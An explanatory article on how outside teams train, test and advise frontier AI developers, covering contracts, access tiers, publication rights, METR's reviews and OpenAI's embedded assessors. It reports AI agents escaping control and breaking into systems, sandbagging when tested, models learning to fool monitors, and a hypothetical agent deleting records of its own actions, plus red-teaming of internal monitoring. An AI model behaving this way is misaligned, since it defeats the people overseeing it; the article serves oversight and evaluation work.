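# Outside teams that train, test and advise frontier AI developers: consent, scope and control

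## What are outside teams, and why do AI developers let them in?

Outside teams are people who train, test or advise an AI company while another organisation employs them. The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI made the most capable systems as of September 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), but there are others. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of published safety policies that also covers Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

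The teams come from nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. Most have worked through remote access to a model, but since the autumn of 2026 a few have had desks and laptops inside a developer's offices. The developer invited them in nearly every case, and that determines much of what they can see and publish.

### Training, testing and advice

Outside trainers supply the human judgments that a model learns its behaviour from, but they don't assess whether the model is safe. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a 2023 profile of Anthropic, described the standard technique, reinforcement learning with human feedback. The developer hires workers to judge a model's answers, builds a model of human preferences from their judgments, and uses it to train the system the public will use.

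Advisers give opinions on how a product should behave or how a company should study a risk. For example, OpenAI consults a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI about mental health and users' well-being.

Testers are outside teams that assess models or safety practices. They are also called evaluators, or "assessors" by OpenAI. Most of the argument since September 2026 has been about testers, because their findings can contradict what a developer has told the public.

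### What the testers do

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. A pre-deployment evaluation is a team's test of a checkpoint or a finished model before its public release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI divided its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of method, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about what a model can do. Outside groups examined the ability of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to work alone on long tasks, deceive or evade oversight, plan laboratory work in biology and mount cyberattacks. METR measured the model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, contributed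 a test of practical virology knowledge.

OpenAI gave these groups early checkpoints and some of its own results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model both with and without its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI allowed this because some problems may show up only there, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability when it detects a test.

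In a review of method, outsiders assess an experiment that the developer ran itself. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and alter. A malicious user might retrain such a model to help with biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI tried this itself, making the model as dangerous as possible and measuring how capable it became. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI shared its procedure and results with outside reviewers over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. The arrangement is sensible but limited, because the reviewers do not run the experiment themselves and rely largely on evidence the developer selects.

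When subject experts probe a model, the company draws even more of the conclusion itself. OpenAI invited specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice and how much it would help someone like themselves. They reported through surveys, and OpenAI used the answers in its own assessment of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

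OpenAI distinguishes all this from red teaming, which AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* defined as deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave in order to expose flaws. A red team attacks a particular safeguard to find where it breaks. The target need not be a model. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on part of the system with which Anthropic monitors the AI agents working inside the company. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, with little or no supervision.)

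A risk report is a developer's written argument about the dangers its models pose and how well it has contained them. An outside team may review the report without testing any model itself. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or longer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary external testers, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to employees directly.

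### Why a developer would want them, and why it might not

The most straightforward reason to let outside teams in is their expertise. A virologist knows which step of a protocol beginners fail at, and a software company may employ nobody who does. But the developer can also be the one with the scarce skills and machines, as in the gpt-oss case.

On the evidence so far, a better reason is that outsiders find problems a developer misses. OpenAI wrote that outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a team to find what it expects in its own work. The three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring revealed several vulnerabilities new to the company. In October 2026, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It also revealed several new vulnerabilities, even though both companies had strong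 reasons to find them first.

Developers also let outside teams in for credibility. A developer knows things about its models that it will not publish, because they would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as the way round this, because they see the confidential material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged the weakness of relying on a developer's own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights a passage in which he notes that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

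Credibility is also worth money, which invites suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry, and asked whether that industry should police itself at all. Answering that objection would take an evaluator who can see enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion and is free to publish it, rather than one the developer has picked.

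Developers have equally concrete reasons to keep outsiders away, and the first is the risk of leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, cited people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Another source told Reuters that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. This overlap seems to be the hardest part of the problem, and better security does not remove it. Details of training, for example, are commercially sensitive, but anyone checking whether training had taught a model to deceive would want to see them.

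Delay matters because the developers are racing. The gpt-oss review took weeks. In September 2026, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* noted that each new capability could help justify a funding round or a share offering, and that both companies were preparing for share offerings.

No company cites embarrassment as a reason for keeping outsiders out, but NPR reported that independent researchers had found further incidents of OpenAI agents escaping control, which the researchers said the company had known about and kept quiet. Contact with outsiders can also be sensitive for staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, citing its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed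 because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

### From the 2023 pilots to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early checkpoints with the launch of GPT-4 that month. The main tester in those first pilots was ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which became the separate organisation METR in December 2023. The pilots took place under non-disclosure agreements, and METR has said it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

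Over the next three years, outside testing came to cover developers' practices as well as their models. In January 2025 METR argued that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release, when the developer may already be using it internally and thieves may already be able to steal it. METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss methods and an Anthropic pilot report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025, and in 2026 it tested the companies' internal monitoring by attacking it. It still tested models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but more and more of the questions were about how a company trained its models, how it used them internally, and whether its account of the risks was sound.

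Those questions became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic disclosed another such case in early September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote in a series of posts that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers from both US parties responded to the posts.

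### What Amodei and Altman promised

Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed a three-step plan. The second step needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement among governments. A company can take the first step alone, and Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, while calling on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

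Amodei promised to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. The alignment work would cover the training process as well as the finished model. The team's listed jobs do not include approving or blocking a release. In a post on X the same day, Amodei called the access "permanent" and "employee-level", which is slightly stronger than the essay's wording. Reuters later reported that Amodei had also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

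Verification was the reason for starting here. If rival companies agree to slow down, each needs a way to confirm that the others have done so without relying on their word. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Amodei's view that people inside a developer can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X within hours. In the post, reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026), he described a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" as "a great idea, and we will do the same", and said that OpenAI would have more to share soon. He listed no tasks, gave no duration or start date, and didn't mention publication, unless "the same" covers everything Amodei had written. Days later OpenAI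 added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

The two companies then moved at different speeds. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with some exclusions. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that legislation include embedded evaluators.

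OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a set focus and receives "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what its evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of partners and the planned work, but argued that this was not what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pact of late September, and did not mention the post of 12 September. Mowshowitz looks right on the wording, because access that depends on the needs of a particular study is narrower than that of an employee, who can notice something odd during other work and follow it up. However, Altman never defined the phrase, and OpenAI called the agreements a first phase.

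### Consent, scope and control

Three questions apply to every arrangement in this field, and their answers determine how far an actual contract is from "employee-like access". The first is who consents to the team's presence, and whether that party can withdraw consent. The second is which questions, models, periods and evidence the team may examine. The third is who controls the result, meaning who writes it, who can cut it, who publishes it and who has to act on it.

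A developer can consent to an outside review without controlling its verdict, as a 2026 case shows. In February, Anthropic issued a risk report arguing, among other things, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic agreed to let METR review the section on that risk, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and gave it additional non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published the review on 8 May, about three months after the report's date, and Anthropic remained free to act on it or not.

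## What do outside trainers and advisers do?

AI developers buy much of their training material from other firms and sometimes ask outsiders how to improve their safety work. These trainers and advisers work for the developer and usually have no duty to the public. They matter to outside evaluation partly because they already receive some of the secrets that developers hesitate to show evaluators. Goodfire, which OpenAI lists among its assessors, also does work that looks much more like advice than assessment.

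### From a written task to a changed model

Suppliers of training data recruit specialists such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, and sell their work to developers. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, and describes their expert-made datasets as a major reason models kept improving after developers had collected most of the web.

The simplest thing outside trainers produce is a worked example. For instance, a lawyer writes a request that a client might make, then the answer a good lawyer would give. The developer trains the model to predict that answer piece by piece, adjusting the model's weights so that similar answers become more likely.

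Experts can also grade answers, which takes less of their time. In the feedback method described earlier, workers usually choose between pairs of answers. A model of their preferences gives each answer a score, r, and calculates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developer fits the scores to the workers' recorded choices, then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. If the workers tend to favour long or flattering answers, the main model will learn to write them.

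Choosing the better of two answers gives little information about the quality of specialist work, so contractors also write rubrics, lists of criteria with points attached. A rubric for a memo about a lease might award five points for noticing that the tenant gave notice late and three for citing the right clause, and deduct four for an invented court case. Another model can check each criterion and add up the points. In reinforcement learning, the developer has its model attempt the task many times, then adjusts the model to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. The contractor's criteria therefore determine what counts as success in thousands of attempts, all scored without a person reading them.

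A supplier may build a simulated workplace, called an environment, for training agents. The supplier copies the software an office uses, fills it with invented customers and emails, and sets a task, such as refunding a customer the shop charged twice. When the agent finishes, a program checks the records, and the developer trains the model on the result. Mistakes in the checking program can teach the model the wrong behavior. If the program checks only that the right customer got a refund, an agent that refunds every customer will pass, and training will reinforce refunding everyone.

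The developer still decides which material to use, in what proportions and for how long, so a supplier has a lot of influence over particular skills but very little over the finished model.

### What the contractor knows

Contractors see the task, the instructions and often the answers of an unreleased model. Suppliers commonly give projects code names, so contractors may not know which company ordered the work. They also don't normally learn what other data went into training or how the resulting model behaved. They could therefore report troubling instructions, but could hardly judge whether the model was safe.

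When a developer commissions work, contractors normally sign over their rights and the developer owns the result. A supplier that builds a dataset or environment at its own expense can instead keep ownership and license it to several developers.

The public can learn very little about this work. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers the models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said that human trainers supplied some of the data, but it scored zero on naming the main sources of new human-made data, publishing its instructions to the trainers, and describing their pay, location and protections. It also scored zero on naming any financially independent organisation with direct access to the training data.

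Developers control suppliers by requiring confidentiality agreements and by separating projects so that people working on one can't browse another. They can also stop sending work, which is probably the strongest control because it takes effect immediately and doesn't require proof that anyone broke a rule. Losing work this way is an ordinary commercial risk for a data supplier, but an evaluator who could lose access as easily would have a reason to avoid findings the developer wouldn't like.

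### When a rival buys into the supplier

Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers in June 2025, when Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale's other customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, which compete with Meta.

Reuters reported within days that Google, the largest of these customers, planned to cut its ties with Scale, and that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and they feared that Meta could learn their research plans. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but it had reportedly begun months before the deal, so Meta's investment can't be the whole explanation.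 In July, Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff, and said it had expanded too quickly.

Scale insisted that it remained independent and would keep protecting customers' data. No public evidence shows that Meta obtained a rival's secrets. The customers' confidentiality agreements presumably did not change with the deal, but a company that would profit from a leak now owned nearly half of Scale. Google acted without waiting for a leak, which suggests that developers judge a supplier by its owners as well as its contract.

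### What the Mercor breach exposed

Mercor, a three-year-old supplier valued at $10 billion, faced a risk of data theft in 2026. Attackers reached the company in late March through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, according to the incident notice summarised in teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This was a supply-chain attack, in which intruders compromise a piece of software to reach the organisations that use it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

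The extent of the theft is less certain. The blogger ajing (2026), drawing on published security research and news reports, describes a claimed theft of four terabytes. The data reportedly included 84 workspaces on Airtable, an online database service, containing training data, rubrics and preference judgments made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Next Web (2026) says more cautiously that the breach may have exposed developers' methods of selecting data, their instructions to labellers and their training strategies. It considers the methods more valuable than the data because competitors can rebuild a dataset more easily than they can work out a training method.

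Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor after a data breach, two sources told Wired (reported in AI News, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). Other large developers were reconsidering their own contracts. In early April, OpenAI was investigating the breach but had not paused its projects.

The people doing the training also lost control of their own information. In *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal (2026) counted at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks. The data allegedly exposed included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. A supplier that takes screenshots while people work may also be copying its customers' confidential tasks.

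Separating projects can stop a curious contractor from seeing a rival's work, but it gives much less protection against an intruder who is already inside the supplier's systems. If the reported contents are right, one break-in reached material from six competing companies. This weakens the argument that leaks are a special reason to keep evaluators out, because developers had already accepted a large risk of leaks to get the data they needed. The argument still has some force, since an embedded evaluator may ask for source code and unreleased models, which are more central to the business than anything a data supplier handles.

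### Advice on an experiment: METR and gpt-oss

An adviser can change how a developer tests a model without taking part in the decision that follows. The gpt-oss review is the best-documented example. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the larger gpt-oss model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. "High" is a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

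OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang as reviewers. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, details of the retraining data and results from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total.

METR made 17 of these recommendations and published its own account on 23 October 2025. OpenAI had required beforehand that each recommendation concern catastrophic risk, improve the evaluations or the "elicitation" (the methods for drawing out the most a model can do), and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

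Within those limits, METR gave specific advice about ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a small fault in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for checks on the test and for retraining on data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also used o3 to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and added these to the training data so that the retrained model could practise finding them.

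METR counted the results by category:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented | Implemented among those marked high-urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | None marked |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

This makes eight of 17 recommendations, whereas OpenAI counted nine. The extra one is probably a recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed. METR did not judge strictly. It had asked for graphs showing how performance on the biology and cybersecurity tests rose as the model used more computation to answer, and it accepted a graph for a single test. OpenAI took most of the advice about getting the model to perform at its best in tests, but only a third of the advice about extra tests. The only mitigation proposal was made under an earlier version of the guidelines that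 had allowed such proposals.

The partly addressed recommendation was the most important of the 17. METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. METR could therefore help OpenAI run a better experiment without knowing what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

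METR also could not describe every change it had seen. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR said its conclusions stayed the same. The review is still unusually useful because readers can compare what an adviser asked for with what the developer did.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire's engagement is harder to classify. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as a "pilot embedded assessor", as it does the other three organisations that signed agreements in November 2026. Those three are to examine particular training runs, safeguards and tests.

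Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training to debug them and improve their alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the focus as "model forensics", which means searching a model's internal computations for known risks and anomalies that ordinary monitoring may miss.

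A common tool for this is a probe. Researchers record the numbers passing through a network when it is inventing facts, for example, and when it isn't, then fit a simple detector to tell the two apart. Running the detector on successive checkpoints can show whether training is strengthening this tendency, perhaps before anyone notices it in the answers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objected that nobody had explained what "deep access" to OpenAI's systems meant. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. His description seems fair. Finding faults for the people who can fix them is valuable, but a customer receiving technical help is in a different position from a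 company under assessment.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and rules on conflicts of interest have to deal with ties like these. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the company several times during the summer's security incidents. According to IT之家, the talks ended without a sale because Goodfire's managers saw more value in staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. That is tiny compared with Meta's stake in Scale, but it gives one of OpenAI's main rivals a small interest in a firm that is studying OpenAI's training runs.

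### Can one team improve a training run and assess it?

A team that diagnoses a problem in a model is naturally suited to repairing it. In September 2026, Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described work that Goodfire had done with the institute's openly published training materials. Goodfire predicted changes in a model's behaviour before a full training run, traced a decline in safety to individual examples in the preference data, and tested targeted changes meant to reduce that decline. Handing the repair to another team would have wasted much of what Goodfire had learned from the diagnosis.

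If a team uses the same detector to choose what to repair and to check the repair, a clean result is weak evidence that no problems remain. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation and the detector catches 90 of them. The developer trains away the misbehaviour in those 90 and runs the detector again. It now finds nothing, but the model still misbehaves in the ten situations the detector could never catch. This can happen even if the model isn't deceiving anyone.

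Training a model directly against a detector could backfire, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discussed this danger in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. They argued that AI is advancing too fast to leave any way of understanding it unexplored, and that the details of the method determine whether a model learns to fool its monitors. They also acknowledged that their own techniques for shaping training were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Monitoring a training run does not by itself create this problem, but Goodfire's stated purpose at OpenAI includes improving alignment, so it is unclear whether the detectors' readings will be used in training.

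One team can therefore do both jobs if the aim is to help OpenAI's researchers, who can see the evidence and run further tests. If Goodfire reported a serious fault, the public would have good reason to believe it, because the report would reflect badly on its customer and perhaps on its own repair work. If Goodfire reported that the fault was gone, a team that had not worked on the repair would need to confirm this with tests that had not been used in training.

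## On what terms does a developer consent?

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale. To test an unreleased one, read internal documents or question staff, an outside team needs the developer's permission, which nearly always comes through a contract. Lawmakers are beginning to require outside evaluation, but in November 2026 access for groups such as METR still depended on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out. In a comment on an older post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a SecureBio member had explained that the group wanted to test models for biological dangers before release but, without a government mandate, had to arrange this with each developer.

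### What the two sides agree in advance

In the contract, the developer and the team settle who may enter, for how long, for what purpose, and how either side can leave.

A developer may admit a whole organisation or only certain people from it. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers six METR staff. Their colleagues can't see their work, even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

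The length of a visit affects what a team can find. Three weeks was enough for METR to attack Anthropic's monitoring and find holes in it. METR's later study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Checking that a company keeps a promise would take even longer, because the company might keep it only while the team is there.

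The stated purpose determines which questions the team may pursue. The gpt-oss review, for example, did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. A team that notices something worrying outside that purpose may have no right to the documents that would explain it.

The terms for ending the work get the least attention. A contract might let either side leave at any time, after a notice period, or only if the other side breaks its terms. It also needs to cover what happens afterward, including whether the outside team may publish what it has already found.

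Developers and outside teams negotiate all of these terms. The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR negotiate the agreements for a pilot with four developers in 2026. That October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### The early pilots

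In the 2023 pilots, the team that became METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies were also not formally expected to use the results in deciding whether to release the models.

The testers also had poor technical access. In its system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model and its risks, OpenAI acknowledged that they had tried several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). They never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions' ability to seek power. OpenAI said a reliable judgment would require the testers to repeat the work on the final model, with fine-tuning of their own.

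METR has since said that nobody should describe this work as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. It called the pilots informal trials of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and denied that they provided meaningful oversight. Some people believed that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw anything frightening, but the terms of the pilots gave it no right to do so in public. METR wanted to correct this belief to avoid giving the companies an unearned reputation for safety.

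### The Frontier Risk Report

By February 2026 METR could get much better terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

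Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

None of the four companies had a right to approve that public report. This was a gain over earlier agreements, which had obliged METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

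Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without mention.

The right to leave silently was the more serious concession. METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. If five companies joined such an exercise and one left after METR found alarming problems there, the public would read about four companies with moderate problems and never learn that there was a fifth. METR reported no departures from the 2026 pilot, but under these terms it would not have reported any.

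METR openly said that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

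Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but an evaluator with a reason to keep a company happy may come to see more claims as weak or marginal, and nobody outside can check. Avoiding comparisons probably hurt the public more, because a lawmaker or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies had the worst problem.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic set out a general scheme for its evaluators, with three levels of access. The accounts by Reuters and the French technology site Clubic give these terms:

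| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators reported in it, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise in public | None |
| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier | METR |

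Newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report. In October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, dated August 2026. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Neither Reuters nor Clubic placed Accenture in a tier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture for its work.

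It is reasonable to test a new partner's discretion before showing it more secrets. But Anthropic also decides who moves up a tier, so an evaluator in the first tier has to satisfy the company it is reviewing to get the right to publish without its approval. METR had a long record by the time it received the top level of access. It had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times since October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*.

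Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's six staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. They may not share customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the networks). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

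The team may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations.

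### One bad finding in each tier

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents by staging 100 cases in which an agent tries to delete the record of its own actions. The system misses 30 of them, but Anthropic's latest risk report has described it as reliable.

In the first tier, the evaluator could report its finding to Anthropic and ask to publish it. If Anthropic refused, the evaluator could negotiate a milder wording or decline to work with the company again, but the finding would stay private. The evaluator's confidentiality terms would determine whether it could announce the refusal. An evaluator whose scope covered only biological weapons would not have run the test.

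In the second tier, the evaluator could publish the result without asking. Anthropic might require it to leave out how the agents escaped notice, if that fell into one of the agreed categories. Readers would still learn that the system missed 30 attempts in 100, and the evaluator could add that it disagreed with the cut. However, if the categories were vague enough to cover the failure rate too, readers would learn only that the system had some weakness, and the evaluator's freedom from a veto would be worth much less.

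METR's team, in the third tier, could publish on similar terms but would probably have more to publish, because it could ask the engineers whether they had known about the weakness and look for earlier test results. If it found that the engineers had measured the same failure rate a month before Anthropic called the system reliable, it could report that Anthropic had misled the public, which is far more serious than a fault in a monitor.

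### Can a developer that is free to leave be accountable?

The case for voluntary entry is that nobody yet knows how to do this work well enough to make it compulsory, and a legal duty to admit auditors would not by itself settle what they should check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Anthropic said that month that there were similarly no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

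Voluntary arrangements let both sides work out the terms by trial and error. METR described the Frontier Risk Report as a process with no established template, and by December 2026 it had piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The terms also improved quickly. In 2023 the evaluators had no right to disclose anything, and three years later METR could publish findings about Anthropic without the company's approval. Public alarm and the prospect of legislation presumably helped, so voluntary cooperation doesn't deserve all the credit.

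The argument against voluntary entry is that it makes mild findings more likely. A developer can choose evaluators it expects to be lenient, and those evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A developer with something to hide can refuse to take part. Mother Jones reported that critics doubted METR could act as a check on Anthropic while it relied on the company's cooperation.

METR's published work looks critical. It reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report when Anthropic was already planning changes to the text. METR published one review of the section as first received and another that accounted for the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the original review. The updated review still found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Five months after publication, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

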